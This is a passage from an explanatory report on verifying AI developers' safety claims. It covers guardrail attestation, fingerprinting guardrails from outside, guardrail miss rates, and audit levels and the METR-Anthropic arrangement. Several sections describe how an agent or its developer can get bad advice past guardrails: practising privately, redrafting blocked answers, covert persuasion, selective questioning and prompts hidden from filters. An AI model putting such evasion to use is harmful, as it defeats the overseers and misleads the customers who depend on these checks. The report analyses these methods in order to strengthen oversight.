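The table compares how far the demonstration and the improved design would constrain the advice company.

| What the company controls | Published demonstration | Improved design |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for blocking | The measurement fixes it if it is among the wrapper's settings. | Same |
| Text that the guardrail reads | The source code shows what the wrapper sends, but the proof leaves out the question. | The proof covers the whole conversation. |
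| Model that judges the answers | An outside service runs it, without proof of which model it is. | The measurement includes the model's weights. |
| Formatting after the check | Customers can detect changes if they compare the hashes themselves. | The customer's phone rejects altered text. |
| Unprompted alerts | The company can send them from another machine. | The phone rejects alerts without a valid proof. |
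| The agent's own model and later fine-tunes | The proof doesn't cover them. | The proof still doesn't cover them. |

The last row matters most for the company's income, because the company can keep training its agent to sell high-fee funds. Customers then depend entirely on the guardrail to recognise the resulting bad advice. An auditor who also wants to confirm which agent the company runs needs a separate attestation of the model.

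The company would have to assemble most of the improved design itself. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) surveys TEE-based protections for agents and finds no widely established system that combines them end to end. An honest company might reasonably start with the published version and add the rest in stages. Until then, its customers should treat the proofs as stronger evidence against carelessness than against fraud.

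Someone also has to require the proofs. Jin suggests that the services an agent uses could grant access only to agents that prove they are running behind a guardrail. In the advice company's case, the fund companies could reject any order without a proof, but they earn fees from the same sales and have little reason to be strict. The bank that holds the customer's savings would be a better choice, or a regulator could require the proofs by law.

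The gatekeeper would need to keep the list of approved measurements current. Every update to the guardrail changes the measurement, so if review is slow, the gatekeeper would block replies that the updated guardrail had properly checked. Each approval should have an expiry date, because otherwise the company could keep using an old version with a known weakness.

### Identifying a guardrail from outside

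An auditor can also look for a guardrail without the developer's help. In *Peering Behind the Shield*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) construct prompts that one guardrail wrongly flags as unsafe but other guardrails accept. If a service refuses those prompts about as often as the guardrail does on its own, the service is probably running that guardrail. A second version gets the agent to repeat the prompt in its reply, so the test also covers guardrails that check only replies.

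Yang and colleagues turn the refusal rates into a match score. If r is the service's refusal rate and r_t is the guardrail's own, the score is

(min(r, r_t) / r_t)²

and they count anything above 0.5 as a match. For a guardrail that refuses 90% of its test prompts, a service has to refuse about 64% of them to match.

The researchers tested four open-source guardrails against agents built on two language models. Each model had 11 agents, 10 with different guardrails and one with none. The method was right every time, including on another 36 agents that combined guardrails on inputs and outputs. The margin was sometimes small. When they tested for Llama Guard 2 on the output side, an agent running Llama Guard 3 scored 0.44.

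The method is much less precise than attestation. Two guardrails that other developers fine-tuned from the original Llama Guard scored 1.00 and 0.81 on its test prompts, so a match means only that the service runs the guardrail or a relative of it. The advice company could retrain its guardrail to tolerate sales talk and might still match. The tests covered only open-source, model-based guardrails, not fixed rules or closed systems, and none of the agents tried to deceive the tester. A hostile developer that recognised the prompts could run the guardrail only on those. Yang and colleagues also warn that attackers can use the method to identify the guardrail they have to defeat, although a developer that uses proof-of-guardrail has already published that information.

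An auditor can use this method from an ordinary customer's account, which makes it a good check on the routes that proofs don't cover. The auditor could send the same test prompts to the advice company twice, first with requests for proof and then from accounts that never request it. If only the first set of responses matches the declared guardrail, the company may be running a second, unguarded route. If neither set matches although the proofs are valid, the auditor should look at the outside service that supplies the guardrail's verdicts.

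## When the guardrail runs and stops nothing

The advice company could run its declared guardrail on every answer, attach a valid proof to each one, and still talk savers into unsuitable funds. A proof establishes that the guardrail checked the answer, whether or not the guardrail can recognise bad advice, which is why Jin and colleagues warn against advertising proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety. Guardrails miss a great deal even when nobody is trying to defeat them, and a hostile developer is in a much better position to defeat them than an outsider.

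### How much guardrails miss without an attack

In the proof-of-guardrail experiments, the guardrail model Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe items, and 41% of the items it flagged were safe. Loki, the fact checker, caught 81% of the false statements but rejected 39% of the true ones. A developer can usually make a guardrail stricter so that it misses less, but it will then block more good answers.

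Other tests of the same family of guardrails gave similar results. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 caught 53.6% of harmful responses across several test sets and its larger successor, Llama Guard 4, caught 52.5%. Newer guardrails often do better. According to *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), one small guardrail that checks user requests missed 9.5% of harmful requests on standard benchmarks and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. But ToxicChat, the set of real conversations Jin and colleagues used to test Llama Guard 3, is still difficult. *CourtGuard* (2026) presents a catch rate of 59% on it as a state-of-the-art result.

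A high benchmark score may also reflect familiarity with the benchmark. *GuardNet* (2026) describes a guardrail that had a perfect F1 score of 1 on a test that overlapped with public data, but scored 0 on 200 examples that were new to it. Misses and false alarms both lower an F1 score, and a score of 0 means that the guardrail did not correctly flag any of the examples.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the subject matter. Choi, Kim et al. (2026) built a test of harmful financial, medical and legal material in *ExpGuard*, and colleagues with banking experience checked the financial labels. The table shows F1 scores, out of 100, for recognising harmful financial answers.

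| Guardrail | F1 score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 0.6 |
| ShieldGemma | 1.3 |
| Llama Guard (original version) | 58.8 |
| WildGuard | 82.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 87.6 |
| ExpGuard | 96.7 |

A company could truthfully declare any of the first three, prove that it ran on every answer, and still block almost no harmful financial advice. The easiest way to get around a guardrail rule may therefore be to choose a reputable guardrail designed for some other harm. ExpGuard's score is probably too high, because its makers produced its training data and the test in much the same way.

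Even ExpGuard may not detect the advice company's kind of harm. Many of the test's harmful items involve somebody asking for help with wrongdoing, such as hiding how risky an asset is. Recommending an ordinary, legal fund to the wrong person looks quite different. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that investment advice from language models mostly followed the customer's stated appetite for risk. Such advice can look well judged and still be unsuitable, because it should also depend on how much the customer can afford to lose. A guardrail can't check that without information about the customer's finances.

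### What the developer can do that an outsider can't

An outsider who wants harmful answers from a chatbot has to type messages and see what comes back. Failed attempts appear in the developer's logs and may get the account suspended, as happened to one of the GAO's covert testers. The developer has five advantages over this person:

- It knows which guardrail it has to get past, and usually chose it.
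- It can practise on a private copy, where failures leave no trace.
- It writes the agent's instructions.
- It can fine-tune the model that drafts the answers.
- It controls what happens after the check, including how the answer looks and what the customer sees next.

A guardrail's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well it protects customers if the developer can test it privately. Suppose a guardrail blocks 95% of misleading sales pitches. A developer that tries 100 such pitches on its own copy will find about five that pass, and can then use only those five with customers. The guardrail will still block 95% of misleading pitches in an auditor's test, but hardly any of the ones the developer uses.

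The agent's instructions matter because persuasion doesn't require false statements. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 people chose a free e-book using either a search engine or an AI agent. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. People picked a sponsored book 22.4% of the time with the search engine and 61.2% of the time with an agent that was trying to persuade them. When the agent was instructed to hide its intentions, fewer than 10% of people detected the promotion. Labelling the books as sponsored didn't significantly reduce the effect. These figures may not carry over to investing savings, which is a much bigger decision than choosing a free book. But a recommendation for an ordinary book contains nothing that a guardrail against harmful content is meant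 to block.

An agent can also steer customers through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) simulates a shopping assistant that favors questions about features on which a sponsored product does well. The customer answers truthfully and the recommendation follows from those answers, but the product can still be wrong for the customer. The advice agent could ask at length about a customer's hopes for growth but never about when they will need the money. A guardrail that checks only the final recommendation would not flag it.

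### What theory says about filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that some models can't be made safe by a filter much weaker than the model. Let G be any source of innocent prompts, as long as the prompts are varied enough. Then there is a model M′, and a second source of prompts G′ that is about as fast as G, for which two things hold:

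1. Prompts from G′ can make M′ produce harmful outputs.
2. No filter that runs significantly faster than M′ can distinguish prompts from G′ from prompts from G.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, an assumption many cryptographers accept. A time-lock puzzle is a message that someone can seal quickly but nobody else can open without a set amount of computation. The model has time to open the message but the filter doesn't, and the filter can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

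The theorem shows that such models exist, but it doesn't show that any chatbot in use is one or predict how often real filters fail. Ball and colleagues also concede that M′ behaves in a contrived way. But the theorem's main condition is realistic. In a later version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), they point out that Llama Guard 4 has about 12 billion parameters and that leading models are much larger.

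In the 2025 paper, Ball and colleagues also consider a model that cooperates with the person writing the prompts. If the two share a secret key, no efficient filter, even one more powerful than the model, can recognise the harmful prompts. They describe such cooperation as uncommon today, but a hostile developer could easily arrange it because it supplies the model and can also write prompts.

These results concern messages hidden from the filter, but the advice company doesn't need to hide any. A saver has to read the bad advice to follow it, so a guardrail that checks the answer can read it too. Hidden messages matter more when an agent's output goes to other software, which could decode them.

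Another theorem shows that harmful outputs can be indistinguishable from safe ones, even to an output filter with more computing power than the model. Here harm means something that neither the filter nor the model can measure directly, such as a long-term consequence. If harm is easy to recognise, a filter is easy to build. Some investment advice is plainly bad, such as telling a pensioner to borrow money for a lottery ticket, but it may take years to find out whether a fund suited a particular customer.

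In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove that, for a model that can produce any finite text, a perfect guardrail exists only if an algorithm can always decide whether a text breaks the rule. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases, but not for a ban on every program that would do something harmful when run. Real models have a maximum output length, so a perfect guardrail always exists for them in principle, although nobody may know how to build it. The proof also sets no minimum on the average error, so an imperfect guardrail can still be very accurate in ordinary use.

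Their more practical point is that a low average error doesn't limit the damage an adversary can do. Let α be the share of uses in which an adversary is at work, σ the chance that it gets a forbidden output past the guardrail, and λ the smallest loss that results. The expected loss per use is then at least

α × σ × λ.

Suppose σ is 0.9 and each success costs a customer €500. If outsiders attack one conversation in 1,000, the expected loss is at least €0.45 per conversation. If the developer is the adversary in every conversation, the expected loss is at least €450 per conversation. The guardrail's average error doesn't appear in the formula, so a benchmark score can't replace an estimate of σ for the specific adversary.

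### Taking away private practice

If an independent company runs the guardrail on its own computers, the developer has no copy to test answers on privately. It can still send test answers through the service, but the operator sees every attempt and can limit or investigate them. However, customers' financial questions then go to another company, which everybody has to trust. Jin and colleagues designed their system to avoid relying on such a company, because agents that work across many platforms may have no auditor that everyone trusts.

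Keeping part of the guardrail secret has a similar effect, but the developer can gradually learn the secret. Each blocked answer gives the developer some information about what triggers the guardrail, and Yang and colleagues' method can identify which guardrail a service uses from refusals alone. The operator should therefore change the secret part regularly and give no reasons for blocking an answer.

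A record of blocked attempts would show what happens in the live service. It would also reveal a simpler problem, that an agent may redraft a blocked answer until one version passes. If a guardrail catches 54% of bad drafts and each draft is an independent try, at least one of five bad drafts will pass about 95% of the time. A customer who sees only the proof for the released answer can't tell that the guardrail rejected four earlier drafts. The signed statement should include the number of rejected drafts.

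Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, proposes a format for such records. The system logs each request before any safety check begins, then logs exactly one outcome for it. An auditor can check that

requests = refusals + outputs + errors.

The proposal is an individual's draft and not yet a standard. As Kamimura acknowledges, it can't reveal a request that the system never logged, and the equation still balances if somebody deletes both a request and its outcome. Some designs omit rejected attempts altogether, as the one in *Right to History* (2026) does by default. Security logs normally keep failed attempts because they can reveal somebody probing for weaknesses.

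A signed record can still be incomplete. Many logs link each entry to the previous one with a hash so that later edits can be detected, but *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) points out that such a log still passes verification after someone deletes its newest entries. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) cites a test in which a linked log kept by an agent's own software exposed none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28. For the advice company, the protected wrapper or an independent operator should write the record.

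Even a complete record covers only attempts on the official system. If the guardrail is open-source, the developer can download it and practise getting past it on another computer. Logging blocked attempts is therefore much more useful when the guardrail is secret or a third party runs it.

### Open or secret guardrails

When a guardrail is open, anybody can confirm which code ran, researchers can look for weaknesses, and buyers can compare products. Jin and colleagues want users to demand proofs for "best-practice" guardrails, which the research community would identify through shared benchmarks and adversarial testing. Secrecy makes all of this harder and can hide a guardrail that doesn't work. For example, OpenAI Moderation and Azure AI Content Safety are closed services, and a customer who assumed either would catch harmful financial advice would have been badly wrong.

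The case for secrecy is that publishing a guardrail model lets the hostile developer practice against it in private. Cryptographers publish their designs because security depends only on a short secret key, but a guardrail model has no such key, so anyone who has the whole model can find out in advance how it will judge any answer.

Which argument is stronger depends on the suspected developer. A negligent developer won't practise evading a guardrail, so an open one with proofs is the better choice. Against a determined developer, it is better to run the open guardrail with a proof and have an independent operator add a secret check. Outside auditors should test the secret check under a confidentiality agreement and publish its accuracy on material like the developer's own. The operator should also publish a hash of each version of the check, so auditors can later confirm which one was in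 use.

### Limiting and testing the developer's other powers

Jin and colleagues suggest a text-only rule to protect against tampering. The rule could also require a standard, unmodified model, which would prevent fine-tuning. The developer could still write persuasive instructions, which were very effective in the e-book experiments, but an auditor can read a page of instructions far more easily than the weights of a fine-tuned model. The developer would find it hard to explain an instruction to mention one fund whenever possible.

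A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. If it can only type messages as a customer would, it measures how well the guardrail resists customers. To measure how well the guardrail resists the developer, the team needs its code, unlimited private attempts, and permission to write the agent's instructions, fine-tune its model and change the wrapper. Ball and colleagues likewise conclude that a public auditing body should have access to a model's internals, including its weights.

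The report should state how much time and money the team had, because a determined developer may spend more. The guardrail may still be weak even if the team fails to defeat it, while a successful attack shows the weakness directly, without any argument over benchmark scores. Amer and colleagues recommend that rules based on the meaning or effect of an output specify a tolerated error rate, the expected use and the adversary. A regulator could, for example, allow at most 2% of misleading answers to get past the guardrail after a team with these powers has worked for a month to defeat it.

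### Checking at the customer's end

The proof-checking software on the customer's phone can also run a second guardrail that the company didn't choose. If possible, this guardrail runs on the whole conversation, so that it covers the agent's questions as well as its answer.

Customers can do little to protect themselves by judging the advice. In a laboratory study, *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), participants trusted an extroverted AI adviser more than a conscientious one, although the extroverted one gave worse advice. Asking for a comparison can help. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve models instructed to favour sponsored products. On ten of them, a short request for a comparison cut the rate of sponsored recommendations to 1% or less. On GPT-4o, the rate fell from 45% to zero. But few customers would know to ask for a comparison,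 and a hostile developer could train its agent to slant it.

### Measuring what happens to customers

Measuring outcomes detects harm whichever of its advantages the developer used, though it removes none of them. A regulator could compare how often the advice company's customers and similar savers elsewhere buy high-fee funds. It could use the fund companies' commission records, which the advice company can't edit. Customer complaints are a poor substitute, because hardly anyone in the e-book experiments noticed the concealed promotion.

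The smaller the effect, the more people the regulator has to sample. If 10% of comparable savers buy such funds and 30% of the company's customers do, about 60 people in each group give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the company's figure is 12%, the regulator needs about 3,800 in each group for the same chance. The groups may also differ for innocent reasons, since people who like risky funds may prefer this app. The regulator could rule that out by having some customers randomly given an agent without the company's instructions, but it would need the power to order this, and some customers will already have lost money by then.

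### The advice agent under each defence

In the published proof-of-guardrail demonstration, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched crypto token. The agent advises against it and supplies a proof that the guardrail ran. If the agent had recommended the token and the guardrail had let the answer through, the proof would have been just as valid.

Suppose 1,000 customers ask the advice company's agent about savings they may need soon, so a high-fee fund would be wrong for all of them. The company has practised on its own copy of the open guardrail and found a pitch that passes 90% of the time. With no further defence, 900 customers get bad advice with a valid proof. These numbers are invented, but they show which defences matter.

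| Added defence | Customers who still get the bad advice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Phone rejects altered text | 900 | The company has no need to alter an approved answer. |
| Record of blocked attempts | 900 | The company practised elsewhere. |
| Text instructions and a standard model only | Up to 900 | The pitch can be in the instructions, but an auditor can read them. |
| Red team with the developer's powers | None, if the regulator rejects the guardrail | The team finds the weakness before approval. |
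| Second guardrail that the company has never seen | About 410 | It catches 54%, as Llama Guard 3 did on ToxicChat. |
| Outcome measurement | 900 at first | The regulator can act once the purchases show a pattern. |

The figure of 410 is optimistic. Developers often train guardrails on similar data, so a pitch that gets past one guardrail is more likely than other bad advice to get past another.

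The customer's bank could prevent most of the losses without judging the advice. Amer and colleagues show that exact enforcement is possible when the rule names specific actions and a monitor can see and stop every one. The bank could hold every order for a listed high-fee fund until an independent adviser has spoken to the customer. The 900 customers would still read the bad advice, but none could buy a listed fund before that conversation. This works only if the list is complete and the adviser is honest, and it would delay customers who really want the fund. It also wouldn't prevent harm from advice that involves no purchase, such as telling someone to stop paying into a pension.

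All these defences leave the company's commission in place. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that correcting a system's outputs doesn't remove a conflict of interest while the developer keeps both the interest and control of the system. The advice company would keep looking for pitches that pass, though it would have much less reason to if it earned the same fee whatever the customer bought.

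## Choosing auditors and the strength of the audit

An auditor needs the developer's consent, or a law that overrides it, to fine-tune a suspect model, read its training records or attack its guardrail with the developer's own powers. A developer asked for consent will usually negotiate over who does the audit, what they see and what they may publish. If it wins enough of those points, it can get a favourable report from an honest auditor without falsifying anything.

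### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit deserves. It is meant for companies that build the most capable models, and each level includes the access of the level below.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor takes on trust | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
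| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off, plus written statements from the company | Most of what the company says | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of training logs, records of computation and decisions, staff interviews | That the samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
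| AAL-3, high | Several years | All weights and training data, and authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Sabotaged monitoring, collusion, tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware tests, inspections at short notice | Very little | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

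Suppose a developer claims that it delays the release of every model that scores above a certain limit on a hacking test. At AAL-1, the auditor runs its own hacking test on the model it receives and reads the written policy. At AAL-2, it also repeats some of the developer's tests, reads the records of past release decisions, and asks staff what they do when a model exceeds the limit. At AAL-3, the auditor watches the developer make these decisions. At AAL-4, several teams also check that the developer has no other model that skipped the test.

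In January 2026, AAL-1 was the highest level anyone in the industry had achieved. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for advanced AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They acknowledge that both levels are better at finding mistakes than fraud. A buyer who suspects a developer of cheating should therefore not be much reassured by an AAL-1 report, even if the auditor is highly competent.

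### Treaty-grade verification

AAL-4 has to work even if a well-funded developer cheats at every opportunity. Brundage and colleagues call its results "treaty-grade" because they borrowed from arms control, and they think the United States and China might one day need such checks to verify an AI safety agreement.

One of an auditor's main tools is compute accounting, which compares the work a company's chips could have done with the work it reports. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours, and the logs account for 19 million of them. If each chip does 4×10^14 useful operations a second, the missing 2.6 million chip-hours could have supplied about 3.7×10^24 operations, more than a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The chips may have been idle or broken, so the auditor also needs trustworthy evidence of idle time.

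A hostile developer would try to corrupt that evidence. At AAL-4, auditors therefore take some chips apart to look for tampering, and use open-source logging tools that have been mathematically proved correct. Independently selected teams repeat the work without sharing tools or suppliers, inspectors arrive unannounced, and a red team attacks the verification system itself. The summary of *Frontier AI Auditing* states that such an audit can rule out significant deception, but the detailed account says that a completely new trick or an undiscovered flaw in long-trusted cryptography could still defeat it.

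Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon, and they called both dates uncertain. The logging tools and hardware checks needed for AAL-4 do not yet exist in a form that auditors could use across a whole company. Attestation cannot yet withstand physical attacks by the owner of the machines, as AAL-4 would require. There are also too few qualified teams for several to work independently, and Brundage and colleagues think the work would probably need a government's authority and access to classified information.

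Many of these researchers work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they stand to gain from demand for audits. That is a reason to treat the dates as optimistic, but it hardly affects the descriptions of what each level of audit would miss.

### How a developer can steer an audit

A developer that chooses its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Suppose five honest auditors each have an independent 30% chance of passing a borderline product. If the developer commissions confidential audits one after another and publishes only a pass, it has an 83% chance of getting one (1 − 0.7^5). A public register that lists each audit before it starts would reveal the unpublished ones.

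Even an auditor whose fee doesn't depend on the result may feel pressure to please the developer in the hope of more work. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often treat a client as a threat to a firm's independence when it supplies more than 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. AI auditors would find it hard to stay under such a limit because there are so few leading developers. A specialist firm with six clients that pay equal fees would get about 17% of its income from each.

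Scope is probably the easiest part of an audit for a developer to steer, because every audit has to leave something out. An auditor might correctly find that a public chatbot refuses to help with hacking, but never test the unfiltered version that the company's engineers use, which has access to the company's most sensitive code. The developer can also weaken an audit through timing, because one that starts a week before a launch leaves no time to follow up a surprising result.

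The developer can also refuse particular requests and give a plausible reason each time. When a client withholds evidence without good reason, financial auditors normally qualify their opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw similarly adverse conclusions.

Finally, the developer may control publication. A chance to correct factual errors is fair, but a veto lets the developer suppress a bad report, and a right to withdraw can have the same effect. METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, gave every company participating in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* the right to leave partway through for any reason. It sent the companies a draft as notice a week before publication and told them it was not asking for approval. This protected the text from a veto, but only for companies that had not withdrawn.

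### The arrangement between Anthropic and METR

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access" and would publish its own risk assessments. The company said it can't make all its safety evidence public because some is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors, so it lets evaluators examine the evidence and report their conclusions. *Safety claims are becoming legal claims* (Neely, 2026) reports that six METR staff work with Anthropic's equipment, offices and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto publication, as *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) also reports. It can require redactions in predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. But according to Neely, Anthropic decides what falls into those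 categories.

The terms had been much weaker shortly before. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed part of an August report, and Anthropic could veto the review or redact any of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes that did not affect their conclusions. But they had worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they had relatively little to reveal.

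METR's first assessment with much deeper access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November and examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact "any non-public information", which is far broader than a list of categories. This may be because the work began in August, before the new arrangement. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

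With its access, METR did find something that outsiders could not have found. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was accelerating its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from a figure in that version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's estimate but gave a misleading impression of how close it was to two.

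In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public learned this 16 weeks after 15 July.

The table compares the arrangement with each means of steering.

| Means of steering | What limits Anthropic | What Anthropic still controls |
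|---|---|---|
| Choosing the auditor | It plans to use several evaluators. | It selects them and can end the arrangement. |
| Paying | METR takes no money from AI companies. | It and other companies give METR substantial free use of their models. |
| Scope and timing | METR controls its methods and conclusions. | Its cooperation determines how fast METR can work. |
| Access | METR staff have access close to an employee's. | In the first assessment, it could decline individual requests. |
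| Publication | It has no veto, and METR can criticise redactions. | It decides what to redact. |

METR is most independent of AI companies in its funding. It relies mainly on donations and refuses those from employees of leading AI companies. The companies let it use their models for free and could withdraw that benefit, but free access is easier to replace than an income.

Redaction is a serious weakness because the developer decides what fits the permitted categories. A hostile developer could classify embarrassing evidence as a trade secret, and readers couldn't tell. METR's right to object helps, since a public complaint would damage the company, but METR can't show readers why it is complaining. Letting a second organisation read the full text and rule on disputed redactions would largely solve this. Brundage and colleagues propose giving an oversight body the unredacted report at AAL-3.

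*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that the arrangement is no check, because METR has too few staff and close social ties to the industry, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Still, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold within weeks, which a captive auditor would probably have avoided. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic has admitted METR voluntarily, and a company with something serious to hide would not have to admit an auditor.

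The November assessment was mostly AAL-2 on the scale in *Frontier AI Auditing*. It lasted 11 weeks and used internal data and interviews with researchers. But it addressed only one question, and Brinsa reports that METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models. Continuing access could support a stronger audit if METR uses it to repeat Anthropic's tests and choose its own questions.

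### Evaluators chosen by the state

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors have legal powers that METR lacks. In November, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a law that would require outside testing and evaluators inside leading companies, and let the government block risky training.

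According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, members of the US Congress have put forward three major proposals, none of which had become law by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require the regulator's approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies.

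A developer has fewer ways to steer an evaluation when the evaluator is a government body. The developer can't dismiss it, and the law can compel access and let it read everything the public version leaves out. Regulators who can block sales can also use that power to get answers, as they did with Volkswagen. A law that only requires companies to have an evaluator achieves much less, because they may still choose a lenient one.

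But a government may also have a conflict of interest, because it wants its own companies to win a race with a rival country or depends on the models it is supposed to assess. Political disputes can also determine who counts as qualified. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about catastrophic AI risk. Governments may also struggle to hire enough experts. Unofficial testers, such as the university team that measured emissions from Volkswagen's cars, would therefore remain useful even under a strong regulator.

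Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under a public overseer. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal to inspect the auditors of listed companies. A version for AI could accredit auditors, inspect their work and expel bad ones. The overseer could also assign auditors, so that developers don't choose their own, and pay them from a levy on the whole industry.

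An auditor needs something definite to check, whoever appoints it. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI, because companies rarely make standardised claims about that risk and nobody has settled how to measure it. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. The argument is a strong objection to certifying a company's AI as "safe", but a much weaker one to checking factual claims, such as whether a guardrail was switched on in March or whether a model skipped a required test. Regulators could start with those claims. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, also stresses that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

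### What companies object to

**Security.** Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without its safeguards, and every outsider with access gives thieves another possible route. This concern is reasonable. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and in May tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but considers both incidents near misses.

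Model weights are at risk even without auditors, since thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies. Having auditors work on-site removes most of the risk they add, but a suspected developer may then be able to watch their tests and prepare for them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that protects both sides' secrets inside secure hardware, but so far only with small models that weren't in use. Until such systems can handle large models, auditors should at least keep their unused test questions on their own machines.

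**Trade secrets.** According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the November redactions as protecting commercially sensitive details, but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. Protecting trade secrets justifies withholding evidence from competitors, and perhaps from the public, but not from a regulator or a second auditor bound to secrecy. Companies planning a merger already use "clean teams", whose members see the other side's secrets and stay out of decisions where they could exploit them. An auditor that works for several rivals could divide its staff in the same way.

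Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. A leading developer can afford any of these, and staff time and delay may burden it more than the fee. A start-up may be unable to afford even an AAL-1 audit. A regulator could exempt small companies whose products can do little harm, or pay for their audits from the industry levy.

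### Matching the audit to the case

Brundage and colleagues deliberately leave open which level suits which case, but their lists of what each level can miss suggest the following match between levels and the three grades of adversary.

| Suspected developer | Limited, reversible harm | Severe or irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent | AAL-1 | AAL-2 |
| Opportunistic | AAL-2 | AAL-3 |
| Determined | AAL-3 | AAL-4 |

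A checker can apply the table in six steps:

1. Write down the exact claim, who would suffer if it were false, and whether anyone could undo the harm.
2. Grade the developer by its incentives and record. If it earns more when the safeguard fails, assume that it is at least opportunistic.
3. Find the level in the table, and confirm that the suspected conduct isn't among the things that level can miss.
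4. Find out who chose and paid the auditor, who set the scope and timing, which requests the developer refused, and who could cut the report. If the developer controlled any of these, don't rely on the audit for whatever that control could have hidden.
5. If the required level isn't available, reduce what depends on the claim. A regulator might allow a small trial but forbid the release of weights.
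6. Set an expiry date, and list the changes that would end the audit's validity sooner.

The third step can save money. Suppose a claim has a 5% chance of being false, and an undetected failure would cost $50 million. If an AAL-1 audit would catch 20% of accidental failures and an AAL-2 audit would catch 50%, the stronger audit prevents an extra $750,000 of expected loss for about $550,000 more in fees. If the developer is hiding the failure, the two audits might have only a 5% and a 10% chance of catching it. The stronger audit then prevents an extra $125,000 of expected loss, which is less than the extra fees, and the money would be better spent on evidence that the developer doesn't control. These probabilities are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

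Going by the table, AAL-2 seems right for the advice company, because most losses are limited and the commission gives the company a reason to cheat. A full audit at that level might cost more than the company earns, but its system is far simpler than a leading developer's. An auditor chosen by the regulator could read the agent's instructions, check when anyone changed the blocking threshold, interview the engineers separately and compare sales with the fund companies' commission records. If the company refuses to hand over the change history, the auditor should report that it could not verify the guardrail.

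## Penalties, false-statement law and whistleblowers

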